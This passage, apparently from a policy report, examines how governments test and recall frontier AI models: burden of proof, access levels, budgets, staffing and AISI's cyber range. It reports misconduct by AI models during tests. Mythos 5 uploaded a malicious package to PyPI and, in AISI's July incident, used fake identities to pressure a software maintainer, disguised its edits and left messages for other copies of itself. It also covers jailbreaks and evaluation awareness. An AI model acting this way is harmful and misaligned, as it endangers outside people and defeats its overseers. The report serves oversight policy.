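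A harder problem for Hadfield's scheme is that the immaturity of the science affects supervision as much as testing. If nobody knows how much testing is enough, CAISI cannot easily tell a careful evaluator from a careless one, and developers will tend to hire the one that finishes sooner. CAISI could audit the evaluators by repeating some of their tests, but it would need much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to find elsewhere. Hadfield is probably right that private money would speed up the research, but that is a stronger reason to add private evaluators to capable public ones than to replace the public ones.

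### The developer's burden of proof

Under all three arrangements described so far, somebody outside the company usually has to find a danger before the state acts. A government could instead require the developer to show that its model is safe enough. If the developer could not, the regulator could keep the model off the market or order a recall without running its own test.

Several British bodies support parts of this idea. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats the lack of safety evidence before release as a separate gap from AISI's lack of access, and proposes a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm. It reached this principle by studying discrimination, privacy and the right to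 a remedy. It found that large developers can too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though these organisations often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot a fault.

For frontier models, that is usually the developer. It has the weights, the engineers, the computers and the records of what went wrong in training, and a public tester has to ask for all of these. In a speech on 5 December, reported by Business Quarter, Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, contrasted worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion a year with AISI's £80 million. Metreweli wants developers to open their models to independent researchers before commercial release, and compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine. Hatheway also compares AI testing with medicine. Drug companies run clinical trials under a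 framework set by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so the regulator does not have to repeat every trial.

Moving the burden of proof changes what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, as it was in June, when nobody had shown whether an attacker could extend Amazon's bypass into something more dangerous. The model stays available during testing if the government has to prove danger, but goes offline until testing is complete if Anthropic has to prove safety. If Anthropic had carried the burden, Fable 5 might have been unavailable for just as long, but Anthropic would have known from the first evening what it had to demonstrate.

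It is hard to decide what would count as a demonstration of safety. A drug treats a particular condition, and a trial can measure whether it works and what harm it does to patients, whereas people can use a frontier model for almost anything. If Hadfield is right that nobody can say when testing is sufficient, a regulator who demands proof of safety will either ban every model or accept paperwork instead of proof. Officials reportedly moved towards a ban in June, when they insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass.

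A regulator could ask for narrower proof, such as evidence that a named class of attack fails at a stated rate, or that a model adds little to what people can already do with its rivals. Someone would have to write that standard, which is why the committee lists undefined risk among its gaps. Even if the regulator did not run the tests, it would need people who understand them well enough to recognize a misleadingly favorable result. For example, it takes an expert to judge how much it matters that most of Fable 5's outside testers worked on a stand-in.

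### Limits on the power to recall

The Cato Institute and the R Street Institute, two American think tanks that favour free markets, worry more about the officials who might order a recall than about who does the testing. Cato says Fable 5 left the market and came back without anyone knowing what had made it too dangerous or what made it safe enough. Developers cannot meet a standard they have never seen, and judges and journalists cannot check whether the government applied it fairly.

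Cato calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". The June executive order describes its testing as voluntary, but the export controls followed ten days later. Cato also notes that OpenAI delayed its ChatGPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request. Companies may conclude that refusing a voluntary review is unsafe. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by lawyers at Ropes & Gray, had already described the scheme as voluntary in form while pointing to the institutions it set up, including classified benchmarks under the NSA and a review window that the government manages. Cato dislikes drug-style approval of AI models, but thinks even that would be better in one respect, because the FDA has to give technical grounds tied to specific risks and works within limits that Congress has set.

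R Street is more concerned with favouritism. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. Four months later the administration imposed controls on Anthropic but on none of its competitors. As evidence of unequal treatment, R Street asserts that the same jailbreak worked on GPT-5.5, but Anthropic's tests support only the weaker claim that GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws. Even so, without published criteria, an official who had singled out Anthropic for good reasons could not prove it.

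R Street worries more about the precedent than the individual case, because any later administration could use the same power as a "kill-switch" against an inconvenient company. Foreign governments have also seen that Washington can cut them off overnight without explanation, and R Street expects them to look for other suppliers. Brussels-based CEPS, which wants much more regulation than R Street does, complained that Europe had no say in the shutdown.

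Cato wants Congress to write a law that covers only significant risks and sets out what officials may do about them. It argues that officials who restrict a model should give public reasons and let the company and outside scientists criticise the decision and appeal. Anthropic asked for something similar on the night of the order. This view assumes that unchecked officials are at least as likely to do serious damage as a faulty model is. R Street goes further in this instance and thinks national security experts should worry more about the order's foreign policy consequences than about the vulnerability that prompted it.

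That ranking looks reasonable for the bypass Amazon found. It would look much worse if someone discovered a universal jailbreak that gave every user the hacking skills of Mythos 5. Officials would then need to act within hours, and a full public explanation might teach attackers how to use the jailbreak. An emergency procedure like the one in EU product law would let officials act that quickly, and a judge could see the sensitive details in private. Neither think tank's proposal rules out these measures.

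Better procedure will not produce better evidence, though. If Congress passed Cato's law but left the government as dependent on developers and their competitors for evidence as it was in June, a strict judge would strike down justified recalls because officials could not support them. A lenient judge would take the officials' word, which is roughly what happens now. To work as intended, the law would need a competent tester whose findings both sides could examine, so the law's supporters have a stake in how the government gets its evidence.

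### Questions of fact and value

Time and research could settle some of this disagreement, such as whether governments can see enough of a model without compelling its developer to give access. AISI's early work on Fable 5 suggests that they often can, but its short testing window and the 17-day interruption in September suggest that they cannot count on it. A major developer's refusal to give access before a dangerous release would be strong evidence against Reynolds's view. Several years of uninterrupted early access would weaken the committee's case for a new power, although the MPs could still argue that elected governments should not depend on developers' goodwill.

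The state's ability to hire enough skilled people bears on both Hadfield's view and the committee's, but in different ways. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that AISI has attracted good technical staff despite paying less than companies do, so public recruitment can work. If other governments could do the same, there would be less need for licensed private evaluators. Otherwise, public laboratories would struggle, but so would the officials supervising the private ones.

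It is also unclear how much a test can establish, and the effect of weak tests depends on who carries the burden of proof. If tests can rarely show that a model is dangerous, a law that requires proof of danger before a recall will leave nearly every model on the market. If a law instead requires developers to prove that their models are safe, and tests can rarely do so, it will keep many useful models off the market. People who expect testing to stay poor for some time should therefore care a great deal about which rule a legislature adopts.

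A government might also not need its own tests if it could trust evidence from others. Drug regulators rely heavily on trials that manufacturers pay for, but they know what a good trial looks like. The US government acted on a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also develops AI. CEPS will not accept a developer's own word about hacking abilities, while anyone who wants developers to prove safety has to accept much of what developers say, subject to checks. Governments have to decide how much checking makes a company's evidence good enough to act on, and the answer may differ for a brief suspension and a permanent recall.

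Two people could agree about every test result and still disagree about Fable 5, because no experiment will settle who should bear the harm from a mistake. When a government recalls a harmless model, the developer loses money, its customers lose a tool they rely on and defenders may lose a way to find flaws. When it leaves a dangerous model in use, the victims may be people who have never used AI, such as patients at a hospital whose computers someone attacks. Cato and R Street give great weight to the first kind of mistake, while those who would put the burden of proof on developers give more weight to the second. Reynolds also considers the harm to a country that regulates alone and ends up without the models its rivals have.

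They might also reasonably want a stricter rule for open weights than for hosted models, since a government can reverse a mistaken recall but can't undo the release of open weights.

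## How much of a model governments are allowed to examine

Developers can give governments different levels of access to a model, and the level determines which questions a government can answer for itself. An agency can find out whether Fable 5's safeguards can fail by testing the product Anthropic sells, but it needs a version that Anthropic does not sell to find out what an attacker could do once they had failed.

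### Levels of access

The lowest level of access is the public interface, the chat window or paid connection that any customer can use. It lets a tester measure how the product treats ordinary users and how hard it is to jailbreak. But a refusal doesn't reveal whether the model could have done the task. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a test of Fable 5's hacking skills through this interface would largely measure those of a weaker model. The developer can also close the account of a customer who keeps asking for malicious code.

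With early access, testers get the model before it goes on sale. They investigate the same questions as they would after release, but the developer can still fix a fault or delay the release. AISI found its jailbreak of Fable 5 at this stage. However, the developer may still be changing the model, so the results may describe a version that is never sold.

A developer can go further and supply a version without safeguards, either by disabling the filters around the model or by providing a copy it never trained to refuse. The tester can then measure what the model would do for someone who had bypassed every safeguard. An administration official defended the June order by pointing to what Mythos could do, but no test of the public version of Fable 5 could have checked that claim. Testers also need the normal product, because a version without safeguards can't show how likely the safeguards are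 to fail.

The next level of access is to the model's written reasoning, the intermediate steps that current models usually write out before they answer. Developers often show customers only a summary. A tester with the full text can better tell whether a model failed a task because it lacked the skill, misread the question or stopped trying. Models sometimes write that a task looks like a test, which is one of the few direct signs of evaluation awareness. The written reasoning is incomplete evidence, since a model can reach an answer for reasons that it never writes down.

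A tester who is allowed to retrain the model can give it extra practice, usually on the developer's own servers. If a little training on hacking tasks raises the score sharply, the earlier score was too low. Retraining also shows how easily someone could remove the model's refusals, which a developer should want to know before releasing the weights. The tester still can't see what happens inside the model, and the developer can normally read whatever the tester uploads, so a government may be unwilling to hand over a set of expert questions about nerve agents.

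A tester who has the weights can run the model on its own machines, repeat an experiment without anyone watching and record the numerical activity inside the model. Researchers can look for activity that appears when the model recognizes a test, suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. They can also search for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, though no known method can rule one out. But the weights are only part of the product. Fable 5's classifiers are separate systems, so the main model's weights would not show whether the classifiers work.

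The developer's own test records are a different sort of evidence, showing how hard the company tried to bring out the model's abilities, which results it left out of the system card, and what the model did when no outsider was present. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured tests, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. One of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. An agency with access only to the model could have run it for months without learning this. Records can't replace an agency's own tests, though, because the developer decided what to measure and record.

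Honest records and a version of the model without safeguards would often be more useful for a recall decision than access to the model's internal workings, which is the AEF-1 standard's ideal. They are also easier for a developer to provide.

### Time and versions

Extensive access is of little use if it lasts only an afternoon. If AISI had had only its first day with Fable 5, it would have reported a milder flaw. Short testing periods weaken reassuring results the most, because a tester that fails to break the safeguards in three days might have succeeded on the fourth. A successful break is definite evidence even if it takes only three hours. Retraining experiments need even more time, because the tester has to prepare the examples, train the model and then repeat the original tests.

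Testers also need to know which configuration of a model they have, because a developer can change the filters, the standing instructions or the amount of computing used for each answer without changing the model's name or announcing a new product. A tester who reaches the model through the developer's servers sees only its responses and may not be able to detect these changes.

A developer can easily help testers detect later changes to a model by giving them a cryptographic hash of its weights and settings, a short string that changes if anything in them changes. The hash does not reveal the weights. If the product on sale later has a different hash, the test results may no longer apply to it. But the tester still has to trust that the server was running the version with that hash during the test, unless the hardware can certify what it is running.

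### ENISA's wait for Mythos

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos could outperform people at finding and exploiting software flaws. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that on 6 May Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told members of the European Parliament (MEPs) that talks with the company had not given the office access to the model. Sioli also said the office's "analysis of the model" had found significant capabilities. Without access, the office presumably relied on what Anthropic and its partners had published. Anthropic had declined an invitation to meet the MEPs, reportedly because of the short notice, and 30 of them wrote to the Commission calling for ENISA to get access.

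Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model in principle around the beginning of June. In Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, a source close to the talks said the priority was a framework "guaranteeing secure access". Negotiating the conditions took the rest of the summer. On 10 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which it received about a week after its release on 3 September.

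Comparing Anthropic's five months with OpenAI's one week makes Anthropic look worse than it should. The five months run from April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. ENISA eventually received Mythos 5, which came out in June, so it waited three months for that model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). OpenAI had also been offering the Commission access to its cyber models since May, so the one week excludes any earlier negotiations. Still, three months was long enough for Anthropic to release Mythos 5.1 before ENISA got Mythos 5, and the agency had no access to the newer version, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

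The AI Act has let the Commission demand access to models since 2 August, five weeks before ENISA's tests became public. The threat of such a demand may have helped ENISA get access, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement", and the Commission has not said whether the new power made a difference.

The Next Web points out that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA has. The purpose of the access is also vague. Nieuws.nl describes ENISA's work as testing the model for detecting vulnerabilities, which is similar to how members of Project Glasswing use it. An agency with that kind of access would learn a good deal about what Mythos can do, but much less about how well Fable 5's safeguards hold up, and nothing about Anthropic's internal records unless the company agreed to share them.

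Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the MEPs in May that the lack of access was not a "doomsday" for European security, because companies were already using weaker models to find and fix their own flaws. This is a fair point about defence, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether Mythos itself should stay on the market.

### American agreements and the 30-day window

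CAISI gets earlier and broader access to models. Its predecessor signed the first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and both continue on revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities, where officials can use questions they would not send to a company.

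CAISI often has enough access to measure dangerous capabilities directly. NIST's announcement refers in general terms to sharing information but does not mention the weights, retraining or the developers' test records. The agreements are also voluntary. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that Meta had still not signed one in late June, when the White House was pressing it to take part.

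President Trump's executive order of 2 June created a second route, a voluntary review of up to 30 days. The published text counts those days back from the release to "other trusted partners", so the review may end well before the public can buy the model. A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). AISI produced its main findings on Fable 5's safeguards in about three days, so a full month would be a real improvement, but developers can offer less.

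The route covers only models whose hacking abilities the director of the NSA judges to pass a classified threshold. It would not cover a model that was exceptional at designing pathogens but ordinary at hacking, so the government would have to rely on CAISI's separate agreements for that model.

Outsiders do not know what level of access the order's framework provides. The White House announced in August that it had finished the framework on time, but has no plans to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Only participating companies get the details, and it is unclear whether any allied government counts as a trusted partner. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for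 such an important technology. Keeping the hacking benchmark secret makes sense, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. It is harder to see what an attacker would gain from learning whether testers may read a model's reasoning.

The government has nonetheless obtained early access to models since June. OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 for several weeks while officials reviewed it, and the White House cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with the company's executives, according to DW. Google also gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Both companies had just seen Washington take a competitor's models offline, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how much access companies would give voluntarily without that threat. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a July CNBC report that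 the administration also had to approve the lists of partners who receive the most capable models early. A White House official told CNBC that participation was "voluntary".

### AISI's dependence on consent

Developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to submit new models to Britain's institute, then called the AI Safety Institute. By the following spring, some had not done so. The Commons science committee found that the institute could not get access to some developers' models to test them before release, and it asked the next government to name the companies that had refused (Rowe, *MPs on AI*).

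That finding no longer describes AISI's usual position. By June 2026, the institute was testing Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before launch. But testing still depended on developers' consent. In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

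Two weeks later the obstacle was a White House request that AISI wait for American tests. Citing Politico, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which Anthropic and OpenAI released on 22 September. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, the policy may also explain the missing test of Mythos 5.1. But in June AISI examined Mythos 5 before its release, which is harder to reconcile with the policy unless American testers had seen that model first.

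The White House wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That reason makes sense for a model that only a few organisations have, but much less sense for one already on sale, which AISI or anybody else could use through the public interface. It might still apply to a version without safeguards, and the request probably deprived AISI of that version as well as its head start.

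The US administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. Developers may again share models early but are not required to, and ministers and MPs disagree about whether a British law should require it.

### Open weights and China's registration tests

CAISI needs nobody's permission to test DeepSeek's models, because the Chinese company publishes the weights. It evaluated several of them in 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and later Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, according to NIST. DeepSeek had no say in the questions, timing or publication of the 2025 study, in which its R1-0528 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

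Open weights also deal with the problem of versions, because another laboratory can download the same file, repeat the test and dispute the result. Nobody can do that with CAISI's unpublished work on Fable 5. According to NIST, CAISI's remit includes searching foreign models for backdoors, which would be very hard to do through a chat window. But DeepSeek did not publish its internal test records along with the weights. Its app may also run with different filters, so a result from the downloaded model may not hold for the app.

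China requires most public chatbots to undergo official testing before release. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, tested models with batches of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects, and reviewed training data, which Western testers rarely see. The Chinese state therefore has the compulsory access that British MPs want, but it has largely used that access to check what chatbots tell their users, so a pass is poor evidence about whether a model could help with hacking or biological weapons. The rules also don't cover services unavailable to the public in China, so they are a weak check on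 what Chinese companies release abroad.

### Security, secrecy and the testers' case

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Someone who steals the weights of a hosted model has a copy that a recall cannot remove, and each extra machine that holds the weights is another target. Government machines are not obviously safer. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken the background-check files of more than 21 million people. A competitor could use a model's full written reasoning to train its own system. News of an unreleased model's abilities can help rivals, and testers sometimes leave for jobs in the industry. Officials accept much of this, since the June executive order provides for confidentiality, protection against insiders and respect for intellectual property.

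Testers argue that without access they have to take the company's word. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting AI's results on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". A company need not be dishonest for its own tests to mislead. Anthropic's public contest for Fable 5 used a stand-in model and made the safeguards look better than they were, and AISI found the weakness by attacking the real ones.

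Much of the conflict disappears once each of the developers' reasons is matched to the level of access it concerns. The risk of theft is a strong reason not to copy weights onto a government server, but a weak one for refusing access to a version without safeguards that runs on the developer's own machines, or for withholding the model's reasoning from a few vetted testers. Trade secrets are a better argument for redacting records than for withholding them entirely. Fear of leaks justifies nondisclosure terms before release but is less persuasive once the product is on sale. None of these reasons justifies keeping an agency from knowing which version it is testing.

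The simplest secure arrangement is for vetted officials to work on the developer's premises or through a monitored connection, with tools that let them retrain the model and inspect its internal activity but not download it. RUSI's proposal for standardised levels of secure access would let governments and developers agree such terms in advance, which might have saved ENISA a summer of negotiation. But the developer can watch the tests, so it may learn what the government is checking for and could adjust its next model to pass.

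Secure hardware can protect both the model's owner and the tester. Certain chips can run a program in a sealed area that neither of them can read, and release only the agreed results. They can also certify which version of the model they ran. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for studying data and models their owners want to keep private. Testing on secure hardware is still harder with a frontier model spread over many chips than with a small one, and it suits a fixed set of questions better than open-ended attacks, in which a tester reads each answer before deciding what to try next. For the most sensitive subjects, a classified facility of the kind CAISI's agreements allow may be the better choice, though the government would then hold a copy of the model.

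Governments should seldom need a copy of a model's weights. The main exception is a model whose developer plans to publish the weights anyway. Theft is then a much smaller worry, because a thief would get the weights only a few weeks before everyone else. Those weeks are also the last in which a government's findings could stop the release.

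## Whether governments have the staff, money and computing power to test

A government that gets access to a model still needs people who know how to test it and something realistic to test it on. It also has to repeat much of the work a few weeks later, when the developer releases a new version.

### What a test campaign consumes

IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated the cost of a well-equipped public testing body by pricing the jobs that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI. It consulted members of leading evaluation organisations. A limited CAISI that could run basic tests for the gravest risks would cost $26 million a year. Doing all the jobs the plan gave it would cost $84 million, about the price of one F-35 fighter jet.

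Most of the money would go to staff. IFP allows about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. Designing tests and standards accounts for $24.6 million, compared with $13.7 million for running tests and keeping track of the field. Computing adds 8% to the cost of staff and overheads, or a little under $6 million.

These specialists can't easily stand in for one another. A hacking test needs someone who has attacked well-defended networks, and a machine-learning engineer who can find the tools and instructions that help the model perform at its best. A biology test needs someone who can judge whether advice that sounds plausible would work in a laboratory. IFP expects CAISI to develop its tests on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons with other departments, such as Energy and Homeland Security. After the tests, staff have to read hundreds of pages of the model's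 reasoning to check whether it failed because a question was flawed, or passed by trying every possible answer.

IFP now looks too hopeful in expecting a finished test to last many years before it needs major changes, which would let CAISI later move the people who built it to other work. AISI spent five months building its hardest simulated network, and OpenAI's models beat it the first time AISI used it. AISI can still use the network to see whether weaker models have caught up, but it needs a harder one to measure the best models. Governments should expect to keep building new tests, at least for hacking.

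### Three budgets

Congress appropriated $10 million for CAISI for the 2026 financial year. Transformer and IFP give a figure of about $15 million because they add half of a $10 million loan, spread over 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for government technology. The 2026 financial year ended in September, so unless Congress provides more, $10 million is the better guide to what CAISI has now.

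The same difference explains why two comparisons with Britain disagree. Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while an Associated Press story on ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts the British budget at about eight times as much. Six times $15 million is $90 million and eight times $10 million is $80 million, so both imply a similar budget for AISI. The head of MI6 mentioned a higher figure in December, £80 million, which is about $108 million at 2025 exchange rates and may cover a different year. The £100 million AISI began with was starting money rather than an annual budget.

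On any of these figures, AISI has about what IFP thinks a fully equipped CAISI would need, and CAISI has less than the limited version would cost. The president's budget request for 2027 would give CAISI $27 million, enough for the limited version. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding only to $20 million, the most the House Appropriations Committee's ceiling allows. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million, but its sponsors have not introduced the full bill.

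The EU's AI Office had €46.5 million (about $55 million), according to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That is more than CAISI's budget, but the office has well over 100 responsibilities, and testing frontier models is only one of them.

### Recruiting and keeping experts

AISI employed around 250 people in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. According to the annual report of DSIT, the British science and technology department, for the year to March 2026, AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models. Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. If AISI's total has not changed much, CAISI would have at most about 80 people.

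In 2026, the European Commission told a member of the European Parliament (MEP) that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández says in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that more than 40 work in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Axel Voss, an MEP, had argued that the office needed at least 200 people in its safety and compliance units alone.

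Pay is part of why governments struggle to hire technical staff. In 2025 the AI Office advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000, with very low tax. The standard American federal scale stops at about $195,000, though CAISI's parent institute can pay senior scientists more. Technical staff at the leading developers can easily earn over $1 million. No government will match that, but AISI may pay more than usual civil service rates, and it can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs.

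The AI Office can hire only EU citizens and is under political pressure to balance its staff among the 27 member states. It has recruited some strong people, including one from AISI and another from Google, so good researchers are willing to work in Brussels. But hiring is too slow, taking months, and some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. In autumn 2025 the office had still not appointed a head of its safety unit or a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. At least two of its staff left for AISI that year.

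The European Commission plans to have some of the testing done elsewhere. In July 2026, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (European Commission, 2026) announced a call to set up an EU evaluation capacity, which should be working in 2027. ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre will also build a secure platform for testing AI in simulated environments. The Commission gained the power to demand access to models in August 2026, at least five months before the new evaluation capacity is due. Until then, it depends on its own safety unit, ENISA's help and any outside experts it can engage.

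CAISI has had more trouble keeping a director than finding scientists. Transformer describes its staff as among the strongest technical talent in Washington, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead model alignment at OpenAI. But in April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Burns's former employer. Chris Fall took over and resigned about three months later. A Commerce Department official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always temporary, and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November CAISI still had no permanent director, and Arvind Raman, who runs its parent institute, was doing both jobs.

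Scientists can run a test without a director, but somebody senior has to take an unwelcome result to a cabinet secretary. An acting director with a much larger institute to run has less time and less standing to do that. The Associated Press also reported, citing two former officials, that CAISI's staff now report informally to a White House office. This could get their findings to decision-makers, which would have helped in June. It could also pressure them to soften those findings, and outsiders could hardly tell, because CAISI has stopped publishing its evaluations.

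AISI has changed leaders too, though with less disruption. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, its founding director left for a promotion to its parent department, and a former AI chief at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that the job went in August 2026 to Henry de Zoete, who had helped set up the institute. Ministers also moved AISI to another ministry in 2026, which can unsettle staff, but the move brought it closer to the prime minister.

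### AISI's Zero Energy range

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the best public evidence so far that a government can test a frontier model well. Its testers had built a cyber range called Zero Energy, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. It represents a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

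AISI had planted a weak route for the model to find in earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy, which had many of the defences that a careful company would use. The company's computers and accounts were in three separate groups, for office work, network management and research. Administrators had a dedicated machine for sensitive work, and software watched each computer for attacks. The model began on a machine connected to the network, without a username or password for it. It had to recover the stored, scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research group, which would give it control of the Windows computers there. AISI gave the model this goal but no advice on how to reach it.

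GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although AISI thought it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

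The testers had also misconfigured a router, so the models could disguise their connections as coming from inside the company. This let them reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines that faced outwards. AISI concluded that the models had in effect started as an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is good evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from the inside, but weaker evidence that they can get into one. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

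AISI deliberately switched off some defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models ran without their cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could do. No security team monitored the network. AISI also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly in the simulation. This matters because the goal was to recover a stored password. AISI disclosed all of this, along with the router mistake, so a developer or rival laboratory can take it into account when judging the result.

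If the median costs are typical, the computing for the models in the 23 successful runs cost less than $7,000. The five months of design and building must have cost far more. AISI also needed a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards before OpenAI released the model, and tested it from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Twelve runs of that length do not fit into four days one after another, so AISI must have been able to run several copies of the network at once. A government that starts to build a range only when a worrying model appears will probably finish months too late.

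### The July 2026 incident

A few months earlier the same institute had lost control of a test. In late July AISI was comparing an old range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had given the models access to the open internet and switched off their cyber safeguards to see what a capable attacker could do. In ten of the runs, models acted against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

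In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities to pressure one of them into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left behind messages and accounts that other copies of the agent found and used. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

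AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour. They had found the problem through general monitoring, since nobody had set up a system to watch the test as it ran. AISI had earlier judged open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models, and it conceded that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". In some runs, a faulty prompt had also made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules, but the model misbehaved in runs with a correct prompt too.

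AISI caught the behaviour, told the people affected, published its own failings and planned an outside review by METR, so the episode does not show that it is incompetent. It has since done "extensive work" on containment and monitoring (AISI, 2026), and it kept internet access off throughout the Zero Energy runs. Still, AISI is better staffed than CAISI or the AI Office's safety unit, and it made serious mistakes in setting up tests twice in less than four months, so a new laboratory with much less experience should expect to make more.

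Private testers have the same difficulty. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached real systems during misconfigured tests. A single outside partner had built all of those tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search for such cases, covering roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. People could not have read that many, so a public laboratory checking its own past tests on anything like this scale would also need an AI model to read them, quite possibly one from the company whose models it was checking.

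### Money, people or authority

Money is the easiest of the three to provide. Raising CAISI's funding to AISI's level would cost the US government less than $100 million a year and would probably buy more and better tests. But hiring staff would take time. The AI Office had more money than CAISI in 2025 and still had empty senior posts. Small increases would also change little. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million CAISI could do what it does now "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more".

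Skilled people are harder to get than computers and take longer to replace. The range depended on people who could design a network without an obvious flaw, and the July incident happened partly because experienced people had misjudged what a new model would do. More computers would not have fixed either problem. AISI has had both its budget and its freedom over pay and staff nationality from the start, so it is difficult to tell how much each contributed to its success. The AI Office's experience suggests that the freedom matters a good deal, and it costs far less than a larger budget.

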